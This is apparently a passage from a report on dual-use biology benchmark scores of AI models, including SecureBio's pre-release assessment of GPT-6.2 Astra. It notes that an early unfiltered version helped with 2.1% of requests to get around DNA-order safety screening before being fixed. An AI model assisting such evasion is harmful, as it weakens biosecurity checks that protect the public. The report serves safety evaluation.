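Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b score about the same on WMDP, but gpt-oss-120b leads by 13 points on the VCT and by 9 on BioLP-Bench. Both differences are larger than their margins of error. WMDP scores alone don't show this substantial difference in how well the two models can troubleshoot an experiment.

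Code World Model does about as well as the human experts on the three SecureBio tests, even though it is a programming model. All four models beat the experts on WMDP but score well below them on BioLP-Bench, where a model has to find a fault in a procedure and write its own answer.

Small models lag even further behind. The next table uses the Shanghai results to compare o4-mini with relatives of the two small specialists' base models. The ProtocolQA scores are for the multiple-choice version.

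| Test | Qwen3-8B | Mistral Small 3.1 | o4-mini | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 78.6% | 79.4% | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| ProtocolQA | 52.8% | 47.2% | 64.8% | 79.0% |
| BioLP-Bench | 12.2% | 14.7% | 45.1% | 38.4% |

Qwen3-8B is within 10 points of o4-mini on WMDP but finds the mistakes in BioLP-Bench's procedures about a quarter as often. A specialist model built on such a model could therefore score close to frontier models on WMDP but help much less with a failed experiment.

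Tuning might improve that. OpenAI tried it with gpt-oss-120b, but the model still trailed o3 and human experts at troubleshooting. ether0's developers expect their model to be of little use for such practical problems, though this is a judgement rather than a test result. Meta's comparison on the harder tests includes no science-tuned model. Giving BioLP-Bench and the VCT to Intern-S1-mini and Qwen3-8B under the same conditions would be a direct way to measure what scientific tuning adds.

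### GPT-6.2 Astra in December 2026

The best models now score well above o4-mini. On December 2, 2026, SecureBio published its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, based on versions it tested before the model's release. An early version, with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off, scored about 61% on the full VCT, which includes images, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. Code World Model's 23.8% comes from text-only questions, so the two models' scores aren't strictly comparable, but the difference in questions probably explains only a small part of the gap.

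GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61% on VCT-v2, which SecureBio designed to be harder to answer through shortcuts. Clues in the answer options therefore seem unlikely to account for much of its score on the original test.

The new model did not clearly improve on GPT-6 Astra. It scored about three points higher on the VCT, but the four versions SecureBio tested differed by about as much (roughly 59% to 62%) despite sharing the same underlying model. It improved modestly on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test but did worse than earlier models on the molecular biology test and a test of highly specialised biological knowledge.

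These figures exclude questions the model refused, so they measure what it can answer, not what the public can get from it. SecureBio also tested whether the model would help someone get around the safety screening of DNA orders. The early version without filters refused 2.1% of these requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. Every version with the full safeguards also refused all of them.

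SecureBio now also gives models multi-step tasks. In one, an agent has to rebuild a published biological AI tool from the papers that describe it. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards reached between 77.9% and 106.6% of the performance the original researchers reported. ether0 could not be expected to do this, because FutureHouse did not train it to use tools.
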